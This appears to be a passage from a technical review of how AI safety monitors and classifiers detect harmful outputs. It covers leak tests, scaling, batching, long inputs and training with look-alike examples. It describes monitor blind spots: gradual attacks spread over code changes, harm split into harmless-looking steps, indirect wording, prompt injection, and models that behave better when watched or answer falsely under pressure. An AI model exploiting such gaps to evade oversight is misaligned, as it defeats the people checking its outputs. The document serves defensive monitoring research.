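Nine models acted as monitors, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At a TV of 0, they all scored about 50%, the best possible result. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for that detail scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Some models gave nearly the same verdict every time, even as the leaks became more obvious.

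Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the detail requested. For the seven models tested both ways, average accuracy at a TV of 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to the limit. At a TV of 0, the same instruction left accuracy at 49.2%. No instruction could have helped there, so the result suggests the test contained no accidental clues.

In an earlier version of the test, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and two language models rated all 40 indistinguishable. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ordered, the other customer's value was larger, higher-ranked or later, so a monitor could beat chance by flagging large values. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings. A team that builds its own look-alikes should therefore check for such patterns with simple statistics instead of asking a model whether the examples look well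 matched.

### Missing information and unused information

Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from perfect accuracy into three parts. The first is unavoidable because harmful and harmless texts overlap. The second comes from knowledge the monitor lacks, and the third from information it has but doesn't use.

To isolate the effect of missing knowledge, Xu ran a version in which recognising a leak required knowing which value the test's designer had chosen to mark leaks. TV was again 1, but the models scored 49.8% because general knowledge about addresses or blood types could not help. In the wrong-record version, the models had all the knowledge they needed, so their 39-point shortfall came from failing to use it.

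A monitor that lacks the information to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones needs more to read, while one that has the information but doesn't use it may need better instructions, more training or a stronger underlying model.

#### When the monitor needs a second run

If correct and leaked values look the same, a monitor can find the leak by repeating the request with different data in the other customers' records. If the answer changes, it depended on data that it should not have used. Xu tested whether models needed an actual second run and whether they also needed an explicit rule for comparing the runs. The average balanced accuracies were:

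| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the user's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Given one run and the rule, the models had to predict what a second run would have produced. Their predictions matched the real value 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four values at random. They usually repeated the value they had already been shown. When Xu let them answer that they could not verify a case, they did so in only 12.6% of the cases that were impossible to decide.

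The pattern was similar on records from a real server bug that mixed up customers' data. Accuracy was 51.0% with one run, 63.5% with two, and 92.6% with two runs and the rule. The pattern also partly held for sycophancy, where a model's verdict follows the user's stated opinion. Accuracy was again at chance with one run and averaged 83.9% with two runs and the rule, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, so a team would have to test its own monitor on each kind of failure.

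A monitor with 90% balanced accuracy is still far from adequate for detecting rare harm if its false-positive rate is near 10%. Comparing runs is also difficult when a model words its answers differently each time. When Xu told the monitors to compare only the requested value, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When told to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

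A reviewer can recognise most harmful outputs, such as a nerve-agent recipe, from the text alone. A second run for comparison matters when the failure is a difference in behaviour, as when a model behaves better because its input looks like a test.

#### Longer records

Xu also placed the requested value in the middle of agent records of 2 to 64 turns. In a single run, average accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. The added turns were unrelated to the leak, so they could not provide evidence of it. In real agent records, other steps may contain clues.

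With two runs and the comparison rule, five of the seven models held steady or improved by up to 9 points as records grew from 2 turns to 64, while the other two lost up to 39 points. Those two models' results on short records did not predict the drop.

### Whether larger models do better

Xu argues that the gap is mostly not due to a lack of capability. Its size had no detectable relation to a model's general capability (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71), a trivial program could do the task, and adding one sentence closed most of the gap.

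This shows that poor instructions can keep a monitor from using its ability, but it is weaker evidence that ability doesn't matter. With only nine models, the study could detect only a large effect, and all nine were well behind the best models available when it appeared. The added sentence left 16.2 points unexplained. Noticing without a hint that a blood type can't be an address is arguably itself a capability.

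#### Chemistry questions and the first Constitutional Classifiers

A fairer test of capability compares models of different sizes that had the same training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. They trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that the hit rate at a fixed limit on false positives rose consistently with size.

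They also measured how often a version aimed at chemical weapons blocked harmless material:

| Harmless material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam | 1.50% |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | 26.05% |

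The false-positive rate was 17 times as high on the GPQA questions as on the MMLU questions. If both sets' scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the average score for GPQA questions would be about 1.5 standard deviations closer to the threshold than the average for MMLU questions.

When the researchers compared classifiers with the same hit rate, larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless questions from both sets. They concluded that the high false-positive rate on GPQA mainly reflected the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, and that larger classifiers could reduce it. The rates are now out of date, but they show that a larger classifier may be able to separate harmful and harmless text that a smaller one confuses.

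#### Newer monitors

Evidence from 2026 on whether larger monitors perform better is mixed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that enlarging the predecessor of the HaloGuard monitor described earlier from 0.8 billion to 4 billion parameters raised precision by 0.5 percentage points and the hit rate by 1.7. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for reasoning models, also found that size and the underlying model mattered. However, one 8-billion-parameter monitor consistently beat another of the same size, which *TRACE* suggests may be due to more training data.

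When monitors come from different developers, differences in training can easily outweigh differences in size. In *GLiGuard* (2026), a small classifier beat monitors with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters on average F1, a score that combines precision and hit rate. Some monitors with 23 to 90 times as many parameters as the classifier did beat it.

*Exstill* (2026) compares monitors on harmless prompts that sound harmful. One 4-billion-parameter monitor flagged 9.8% of them. Another of the same size detected harm about equally well but flagged more than twice as many of the harmless prompts. The first monitor's developers ran the comparison themselves, but it suggests that monitors of equal size can differ greatly on such prompts.

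*AgentHazard* (2026) tested monitors on descriptions of harmful computer tasks that had been divided into harmless-looking steps. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, flagged between 15.3% and 16.6% of the full descriptions, so size made almost no difference. The paper attributes this to the models' training examples. A different 8-billion-parameter monitor flagged 27%, so the descriptions probably contained some evidence that Qwen3Guard did not use, although the other monitor may have flagged more readily.

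These results suggest that a larger model helps when distinguishing harmful outputs from similar harmless ones requires expert knowledge, but that size can't make up for poor training or vague instructions. A team whose monitor confuses the two should first try explaining the difference in the monitor's instructions, because that takes almost no effort. If errors remain concentrated in technical material, a larger model is a reasonable next step.

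### Whether monitors follow wording or meaning

A monitor may have enough information and still rely on the wrong part of it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 647 harmful requests. Each was written in three versions that asked for the same thing but differed in how openly they stated the aim. The model Gemma 4 31B replied to each version eight times, and Karne counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied.

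Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. For the least explicit version, of which the model refused 307 requests and answered 340, the results were:

| Monitor | AUROC | Hit rate, refused requests | Hit rate, answered requests | Ratio of hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
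| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

Every monitor caught a smaller share of the requests that the model answered than of those it refused, and a miss does damage only when the model answers. AUROC doesn't show this difference because it averages over both groups. The attention probe's hit rates correspond to a d′ of 2.9 for refused requests but only 1.6 for answered ones.

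Karne checked whether the answered requests were simply less harmful by splitting the requests into eight categories of harm. The pooled hit rate for four of the monitors was higher on refused requests in every category. For 344 requests, the model refused the bluntest version but answered a less explicit one. Two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 86% of these requests, and human annotators rated nearly all of the answers they checked as harmful.

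In a further experiment, Karne calculated the average change in Qwen3Guard's internal activations from the least explicit version of a request to the bluntest. Adding that change to the activations for answered requests, without altering their text, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. A change calculated from harmless requests alone raised it to 96%, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to treat blunt phrasing as a sign of harm even when the request is harmless. This was one intervention on one monitor, so other monitors may work differently.

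#### Changing the harmless comparison set

Karne repeated the measurements with harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. These prompts were harder to tell from harmful requests, and thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of them. Karne raised every threshold to bring the rate back to 1%, which increased every monitor's ratio of hit rates. Qwen3Guard's ratio rose from 2.1 to 5.0 and the attention probe's from 3.2 to 11.3, while gpt-oss-safeguard's rose only from 1.1 to 1.2.

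The bell curves predict some widening, because raising the threshold removes a larger fraction of hits from the group closer to harmless outputs. For the attention probe, they would predict a ratio of about 5, less than half the actual ratio. A stated false-positive rate of 1% therefore means little unless the team also says which harmless cases it used.

These monitors read only the request or the model's activations while the model processes it. An output monitor also reads the reply, which may show the harm more plainly, so these hit rates can't be applied directly to output monitors. The hit rates are still a reason to test an output monitor separately on harmful replies with neutral wording, and to include both blunt and indirect wording in the harmful training examples and in the harmless ones.

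#### Judges that keep their verdicts

Prompted language models may also apply their default standard of harm when their instructions specify a different one. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges, including three trained specifically for safety classification. They first added explanations of unfamiliar terms to the prompts. On 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events after July 2024, the explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06.

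The explanations gave no consistent benefit on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, whose harmless examples closely resembled harmful ones. The judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of the prompts, which was not always a mistake, because a judge that already understood a term had no reason to change its answer. They changed their answers more often when a prompt contained rare words, which suggests that they used the explanations where they lacked knowledge.

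The judges adjusted too little when the researchers gave them two altered safety policies. One policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. Under the original policy, they were about as accurate without a written definition as with one.

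The judges followed the new rules better when the researchers kept the same definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2". They changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most could also apply an invented rule that only ball sports were unsafe, although some still flagged harmful material that this rule allowed. This suggests that the judges understood the instructions but that safety training biased them towards their usual verdicts.

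Sharma and colleagues found a similar effect in trained classifiers. Classifiers that started from a model without safety training performed better than those that started from a safety-trained one. The researchers suggest that the safety-trained model already applied a broader definition of harm, such as treating any discussion of explosives as harmful, which conflicted with the narrow definition they wanted it to learn.

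Harmless outputs that resemble harmful ones are the most likely to reveal that a judge model is using its usual judgement instead of the team's policy, because the two often differ near the boundary between harmful and harmless. Such a judge can still agree with human labels on a standard test, since Alloula and colleagues found no consistent relation between a judge's accuracy and how well it follows a changed definition. A team can test whether a judge follows the policy by reversing one rule in the instructions and counting how many of the affected verdicts change.

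## How much text to give the monitor at once

A monitor can score each output alone, read a batch of unrelated outputs together, or read one long record, such as an agent's whole session.

Batching mainly saves money. A prompted language model has to read its instructions on every call. If the instructions are I tokens long, the average output is n tokens and b outputs share a call, the model reads I/b + n tokens per output. With 1,500 tokens of instructions and 300-token outputs:

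| Items per call | Tokens read per output | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | none |
| 20 | 375 | 79% |
| 200 | 308 | 83% |

Nearly all of the saving from grouping items under one set of instructions comes from the first 20 items. Grouping would save nothing with a probe, which has no instructions to share, and would save less if the provider discounts repeated instructions.

Other outputs in a batch usually provide no evidence about whether a given output is harmful, but other steps in an agent's record may. For example, an agent might open a customer file at step 12, compress it at step 60 and upload an archive to an outside address at step 140. Each step could be routine, and only a monitor that reads all three can tell that customer data has left the company. Ordinary failures can also be spread across steps. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) describes four records of long web searches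 in which six diagnostic systems all failed to reconstruct what went wrong. The cause was often how the agent combined its evidence rather than any single faulty step.

Scoring steps separately also gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If it flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 87% of harmless 200-step records. To reduce that to 1% of records, it could flag no more than about one harmless step in 20,000.

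Giving a monitor the whole record doesn't ensure that it uses the evidence. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), one judge model received every step of a customer-service agent's work, and another received only the outcome. When the agent's reply ended with an invented claim, the flag rate rose by 18 percentage points for the full-record judge and 16 for the outcome-only judge. In 11 of its 41 misses, the full-record judge mentioned the invented sentence but accepted it.

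It may help to track suspicious links between steps instead of rereading all the raw history. Xu cites a study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland of attacks spread over many code changes. In that study, a monitor that tracked such links, used together with other monitors, cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

### Harmful sentences in long lists

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested what happens when a model reads many items at once. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, mostly of social media posts and Wikipedia comments, labelled for hate speech, offensive language or toxicity. For each prompt, they drew sentences at random, numbered them and asked the model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. The prompts were 600 to 6,000 tokens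 long, or roughly 20 to 200 sentences, and 5% to 50% of the text was harmful. They ran 128 trials of each setting.

They also gave the models each sentence alone, with these hit rates and precisions:

| Dataset | Share harmful | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 38% | 89%, 48% | 71%, 59% | 90%, 49% |
| Offensive language | 33% | 89%, 43% | 77%, 55% | 84%, 48% |
| Toxicity | 11% | 98%, 28% | 94%, 47% | 97%, 29% |

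The models missed few harmful sentences partly because they flagged so many. Llama 3 flagged 71% of the hate speech dataset, and its false-positive rate on the toxicity dataset works out to 30%.

The paper presents its long-prompt results as curves, not tables, but the main trends were the same for all three models. Hit rates were lower for sentences in lists than for the same sentences read alone, and they fell as the lists grew. In prompts of 600 to 1,500 tokens, precision could be higher than for single sentences. Both measures rose with the share of harmful sentences and fell when the researchers added harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed. Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which accept longer prompts, showed the same patterns at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens.

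In 1,500-token prompts that were 25% harmful, the models generally did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last. Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two datasets. All three models found explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm, as they did with single sentences. On offensive sentences read alone, Qwen2.5 caught 87% of the explicit ones and 59% of the implicit ones.

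### Why the count improved but the choice did not

When the models read sentences together, the share they flagged moved close to the true share, even though they missed more of the harmful sentences. This can happen because false alarms offset misses in the count. If 10 of 200 sentences are harmful and a model flags 10, of which 6 are harmless, its count is correct but it has found only 4 of the 10 harmful sentences, a hit rate of 40%.

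Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps the model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but that the model lacks the evidence or precise attention needed to identify which ones. When a model reads 200 sentences together, it can compare them and pick out the worst, which it can't do with a single sentence.

When a model lists exactly as many sentences as there are harmful ones, its hit rate can fall as harmful sentences become rarer. Llama 3's single-sentence results on toxicity correspond to a d′ of about 2.7. With that d′ and normally distributed scores, such a model would catch 91% of the harmful sentences when they made up half of the total, 85% at a quarter and 70% at 5%. Its precision would fall equally, because precision and hit rate are the same when the count is right. Much of the effect of adding harmless sentences could therefore come from a stricter threshold, with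 d′ unchanged.

This can't explain why hit rates also fell with length when the harmful share stayed the same, so longer lists probably reduced d′ too. The models gave lists instead of scores, so the researchers could not compare hit rates at the same false-positive rate.

### Safety classifiers on long text

Safety classifiers show a clearer loss of separability. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed short harmful and harmless texts in neutral passages from Wikipedia and tested 15 classifier configurations. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average hit rate fell by 50 points. The d′ values below follow from the rates they report for four of the classifiers:

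| Monitor | Hit rate, false-positive rate at 256 words | d′ | Hit rate, false-positive rate at 32,768 words | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84%, 19% | 1.87 | 69%, 20% | 1.33 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict setting) | 88%, 15% | 2.19 | 33%, 5% | 1.24 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66%, 8% | 1.83 | 15%, 2% | 1.05 |
| PolyGuard | 92%, 33% | 1.84 | 50%, 22% | 0.77 |

Llama Guard 3 also used a stricter threshold for flagging text. If its separability (d′) had stayed at 1.83, the drop in its false-positive rate would have lowered its hit rate to 39%. The hit rate fell further, to 15%, because separability declined.

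The loss was similar with more realistic filler. When real chatbot conversations surrounded the harmful text, the average hit rate of six classifiers fell from 69% to 27%.

Chen and colleagues also split long texts into pieces and flagged the whole text if the classifier flagged any piece. This restored much of the lost detection but caused more false alarms. For 32,768-word texts, the average false-positive rate was 35% with 512-word pieces and 75% with 64-word pieces, compared with 14% for a 256-word text read in one piece.

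### Whether current models still lose items among look-alikes

The classifiers in that test had at most 20 billion parameters, and frontier models have become much better at finding items in long text. In 2025, *Context Rot*, from Chroma, found that 18 models, including that year's leading ones, became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. In a harder test, MRCR v2, a long conversation contains several identical user requests, and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one (*Distractor-Aware Truncation*, 2026). For the version with eight such requests, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists March 2026 scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 at 512,000 to a million, and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million.

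Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The best models now lose almost no accuracy on this task as inputs get longer.

A monitor's task differs from MRCR, where the question identifies an item that is always present. A monitor has only a description of harm, and most of what it reads contains none. *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026) comes somewhat closer to this task by asking models to find the evidence for a contradiction among sentences that closely resemble it. Performance was already breaking down at 128 sentences. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that most of the decline in performance occurred as hard distractors rose from none to 10% of the surrounding text, and that adding more made little further difference. If this also holds for monitors, removing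 half the look-alikes from a batch would help very little.

In Xu's test on agent records, two of the seven monitors did much worse as the records got longer, but those were older models. A frontier model would probably lose much less performance than the classifiers Chen and colleagues tested. MRCR scores can't show how much less, so a team has to measure the loss on its own traffic.

### Why models miss items in long text

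#### Competition for attention

A language model combines information from different tokens by giving each one a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. If the harmful text were a single token with relevance score s*, and the other tokens had scores sⱼ, its weight would be:

a* = exp(s*) / [exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ)]

If the harmful token's score, s*, is 10 higher than that of neutral tokens, it gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 neutral tokens and 41% among 32,000. Three look-alikes with the same score as the harmful token would cut its share to 25% or less at any text length.

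Chen and colleagues found that the classifiers' attention to the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five as texts got longer. When they hid everything except the harmful text, the average hit rate on long texts rose from 48% to 70%. When they instead left only an equal amount of random filler visible, it fell to 24%. Strengthening attention to the harmful text in selected parts of the classifiers raised the hit rate by up to 6 points, while doing the same in random parts had no such effect. This is good evidence that competition for attention causes some of the misses, but strengthening attention recovered only part of the loss.

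Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that neutral text barely affected how well small models recalled a code attached to a named word. Filler made of similar statements cut accuracy to between 11% and 21%, but some of those statements gave a different code for the same word. Nothing marked the right one, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In shorter texts, where similar statements gave codes only for other words, accuracy stayed at 97% or more. Neutral text may have hurt the safety classifiers more because they had no cue for which passage to look for.

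Length may also matter by itself. Du, Tian and colleagues argue that it does in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, based partly on tests that hid the added tokens from the model. Liu objects that hiding tokens creates gaps that don't occur in training. In Liu's recall task, hiding neutral filler lowered the score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower the score. But when Chen and colleagues filled texts with copies of the harmful passage instead of harmless filler, the average hit rate still fell from 85% to 68%.

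#### Position and expected numbers

The position of harmful text clearly affects detection, but studies disagree about which positions are worst. Chen and colleagues found that classifiers detected harm in user prompts better at either end than in the middle, and that the gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. In model replies, detection was best at the beginning at every length. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found that detection was generally best at the beginning, but their models did worst at the end.

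There is less evidence that models fit their answers to an expected number of harmful items. The shares flagged in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists are consistent with this idea, but the researchers did not test it directly by varying the number of harmful items that the instructions led the models to expect.

### What batching costs on ordinary classification

In studies of text classification, batching seems safe for most models. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models classify 3,962 tweets, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per call. At 100 per call, six of the models lost less than 2 points of accuracy and cost over 80% less to run. Two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points at 250 or more tweets per call.

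The safe batch size depends on the task. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), spam detection was most accurate with 16 messages per call, the largest batch tested, while accuracy on graduate-level science questions was highest with two to four. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), accuracy stayed steady up to about 16 news articles or 8 maths problems and then dropped sharply.

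We can learn little about rare harm from these results, because most of the categories were common and accuracy barely falls when a monitor misses rare items. Pipal and colleagues' yes-or-no task is their closest to monitoring, but 59% of its tweets were relevant. Most models lost 5 to 9 points on this task when given 1,000 tweets per call.

Large batches can also produce answers that software can't read. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 returned unusable output for 68% of the items in one batched task. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), the failure rate rose from 2.9% with 10 items per call to 41.5% with 50, while F1 stayed at 82% to 83%. F1 apparently left out the failures, so a team should count them separately.

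### A procedure for choosing the number of items per call

Suppose a team has 300 seeded harmful outputs, some blunt and some indirect, and 20,000 harmless outputs from its own traffic, including look-alikes. It should run the monitor on the same outputs at 1, 20 and 200 per call. In the larger batches, each seeded output should be the only harmful one and be placed at a random position.

The team should measure false positives on batches with no harmful outputs, because nearly all real batches will have none. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, a batch of 200 has a 0.2% chance of containing one. A monitor that tends to flag something in every batch would raise many false alarms.

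The team should instruct the monitor to score every item, not list the harmful ones. The team can then set a separate threshold for each batch size so that the monitor flags 20 of the 20,000 harmless outputs, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without this step, a batch size that only made the monitor less likely to flag any output, harmful or harmless, would seem to make it worse at detecting harm. The team should count harmful outputs without a readable score as misses.

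The table shows what the team might find, applied to 10 million outputs a day, 100 of them harmful. It uses the token counts from the start of this section and a price of $0.10 per million tokens, the lowest input price among the models Pipal and colleagues tested.

| Items per call | Seeded outputs caught | Hit rate | Harmful outputs caught a day | Reading cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 of 300 | 80% | 80 | $1,800 |
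| 20 | 231 of 300 | 77% | 77 | $375 |
| 200 | 165 of 300 | 55% | 55 | $308 |

Reviewers would face about 10,000 false alarms a day at every batch size, so the choice of batch size depends on hit rates and reading costs. Going from 200 items per call to 20 would catch 22 more harmful outputs for an extra $67, or about $3 each. Going from 20 to 1 would catch three more for another $1,425, or $475 each. Paying $475 to catch one more harmful output would be cheap if it contained weapons instructions, but probably not if it was a mild insult.

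The difference in results between batch sizes of 1 and 20 may also be due to chance. The same outputs appear at each batch size, so the team can compare results item by item. Suppose the monitor caught 21 outputs only when it read them one at a time and 12 only when it read them in batches of 20. The difference is 9, with a standard error of about √(21 + 12), or 5.7, so the team would need more seeded outputs to be confident that reading outputs one at a time was better.

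For agent records, the team can compare having the monitor read whole records, overlapping sections or single steps, with thresholds set to give the same false-positive rate per record. Some seeded records should contain one harmful step, and others harm spread over many steps. The team should report the hit rate for each kind separately, because reading single steps will probably catch more isolated harmful steps, while reading whole records may be the only way to catch harm that is spread out.

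## Building the monitor: examples, prompts and stages

A classifier trained only on weapons recipes and small talk can score well by treating the word "chlorine" as a sign of harm, and it will then flag chemistry homework. Developers can prevent this by adding training examples that are harmless but resemble the harmful ones. The same words then appear in both harmful and harmless examples, so the classifier has to learn some other difference.

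### Generating matched pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a systematic way to produce look-alikes. The monitor's developers wrote a rulebook with 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful one, they listed the cues it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate uses a monitor would most easily confuse with it. For arson, the shared cues include "accelerant", "pour pattern" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses are fire investigation, forensic testing and fire-science teaching. HaloGuard reads only prompts, but a team could generate replies in the same way.

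A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin together. The twin keeps the topic, tone and as much of the vocabulary as possible but has a legitimate purpose, such as legal, historical or clinical work. The developers also apply the same formatting and framing to harmful and harmless prompts, so a roleplay frame, for example, doesn't predict the label.

Of the 1.26 million prompts in the dataset, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subcategory, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. The dataset includes ordinary requests because a classifier trained mostly on dangerous topics can start to flag anything unfamiliar.

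The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, which was about nine times its size. The smaller version had a hit rate of 90.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.3%. It is unclear whether the 4-billion-parameter version caught more harm than the smaller one, because its hit rate and false-positive rate are 92.3% and 4.7% in one table but 90.4% and 3.5% in another.

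We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the pairs, because the developers report no version trained without them. They do report that the monitor caught fewer harmful English prompts when translated harmless prompts grew to about two thirds of the training data. Scores may simply have fallen relative to the threshold, since a classifier trained on a smaller share of harmful examples tends to give lower scores to everything.

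The developers also checked 1,420 of the monitor's errors against their own rulebook. They judged that 77% of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks, such as a "harmful" label on "Write a plan for world domination". They stood to benefit from that result, but not from their other finding, that 97% of the false alarms were real errors. The monitor therefore still confuses some harmless prompts with harmful ones.

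Any feature that appears mostly in the harmful training examples, or mostly in the harmless ones, can become a shortcut for the classifier. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence. Translating the harmless prompts too solved only part of the problem, and the small model still flagged 69% of harmless prompts in South Asian languages such as Hindi, compared with 16% in European languages. The developers attribute this to a shortage of harmful examples in the affected languages, but harmful examples made up an even smaller share of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the false-positive rate was 23%.

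### Training with a handful of harmful examples

Developers can generate pairs only for harms they can describe. For rare misbehaviour by a model itself, a team may have a few real cases and thousands of harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether probes could learn from so few real cases. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The other was to detect when Llama 3.3 70B, under pressure, gave a false answer to a question it had previously answered correctly.

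The researchers trained probes with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, then with the same positives and many more negatives: 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. The extra negatives improved the five best types of probe by these averages:

| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in hit rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
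| Honesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

The extra negatives probably helped by showing the probes how much harmless activations vary. For several types of probe, the researchers gave the two classes equal total weight in training so that the negatives would not outweigh the positives. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive then counts 350 times as much as each negative. The gains did not fully carry over to unfamiliar data, and the hit rate on text messages fell by 3.1 points for probes trained on 1–10 spam emails.

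Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write extra spam examples. Doubling the positives this way raised the hit rate by an average of 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the positives ten- or twentyfold worked less well, probably because the probes began to learn GPT-4o mini's style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to each other.

Generated text can distort tests as well. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 monitors, partly on prompts written by a model from the company Mistral. One of the monitors, another Mistral model, caught 97% of the harmful prompts at first, but 94% after a different model paraphrased the generated prompts. The other monitors' results barely changed.

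The probe results are encouraging, but spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the researchers tested only cases the underlying model had judged or answered correctly. Their negatives were ordinary examples, not look-alikes chosen to be difficult. If 1% of a service's harmless outputs are look-alikes, a random sample of 1,750 will contain only about 17. A team should add look-alikes deliberately instead of relying on a large random sample.

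### Specialised classifiers and prompted general models

A team can also prompt a general-purpose model instead of training one. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, found that this worked better than the specialised products they tested. When they asked GPT-4 whether requests were harmful, it caught about 87% of harmful requests, whether plain or disguised, and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. The best specialised product, Nvidia's NeMo, which ran GPT-3.5 with a more elaborate prompt, caught 80% to 86% of harmful requests but flagged 18.9% of harmless ones.

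Another product, LLM Guard, caught at most 3.3% of plain harmful requests in any category. The comparison was unfair to some products, which were built to recognise jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) rather than harmful requests in general.

*BELLS-O* is the successor to that study, and it tested specialised monitors only on the tasks they were built for. The specialised monitors did much better this time. These five had the highest hit rates on harmful replies, with no significant difference between the specialised and general ones:

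| Monitor | Type | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per reply | Cost of 10 million replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $140 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $860 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $9,500 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $1,070 |
| PolyGuard | Specialised | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $2,430 |

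The costs assume that each monitor handles one reply at a time. Processing many replies in parallel would cut Qwen3Guard's cost to about $110.

The false-positive rates in the test look better than they would be in practice because the researchers left out borderline cases and used only 300 harmless examples. A monitor that flags none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms in 10 million outputs.

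General models raised fewer false alarms than specialised monitors on harmless requests written in the form of jailbreaks. The median general model flagged 14.2% of these requests, while the median specialised monitor flagged 50.4%. Waibl and colleagues suggest that many specialised monitors respond to the unusual form instead of the content.

Specialised monitors were better than general models at detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. One specialised monitor, PIGuard, caught 92.1% of injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. However, the researchers had asked the general models to look for harm, not injection, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

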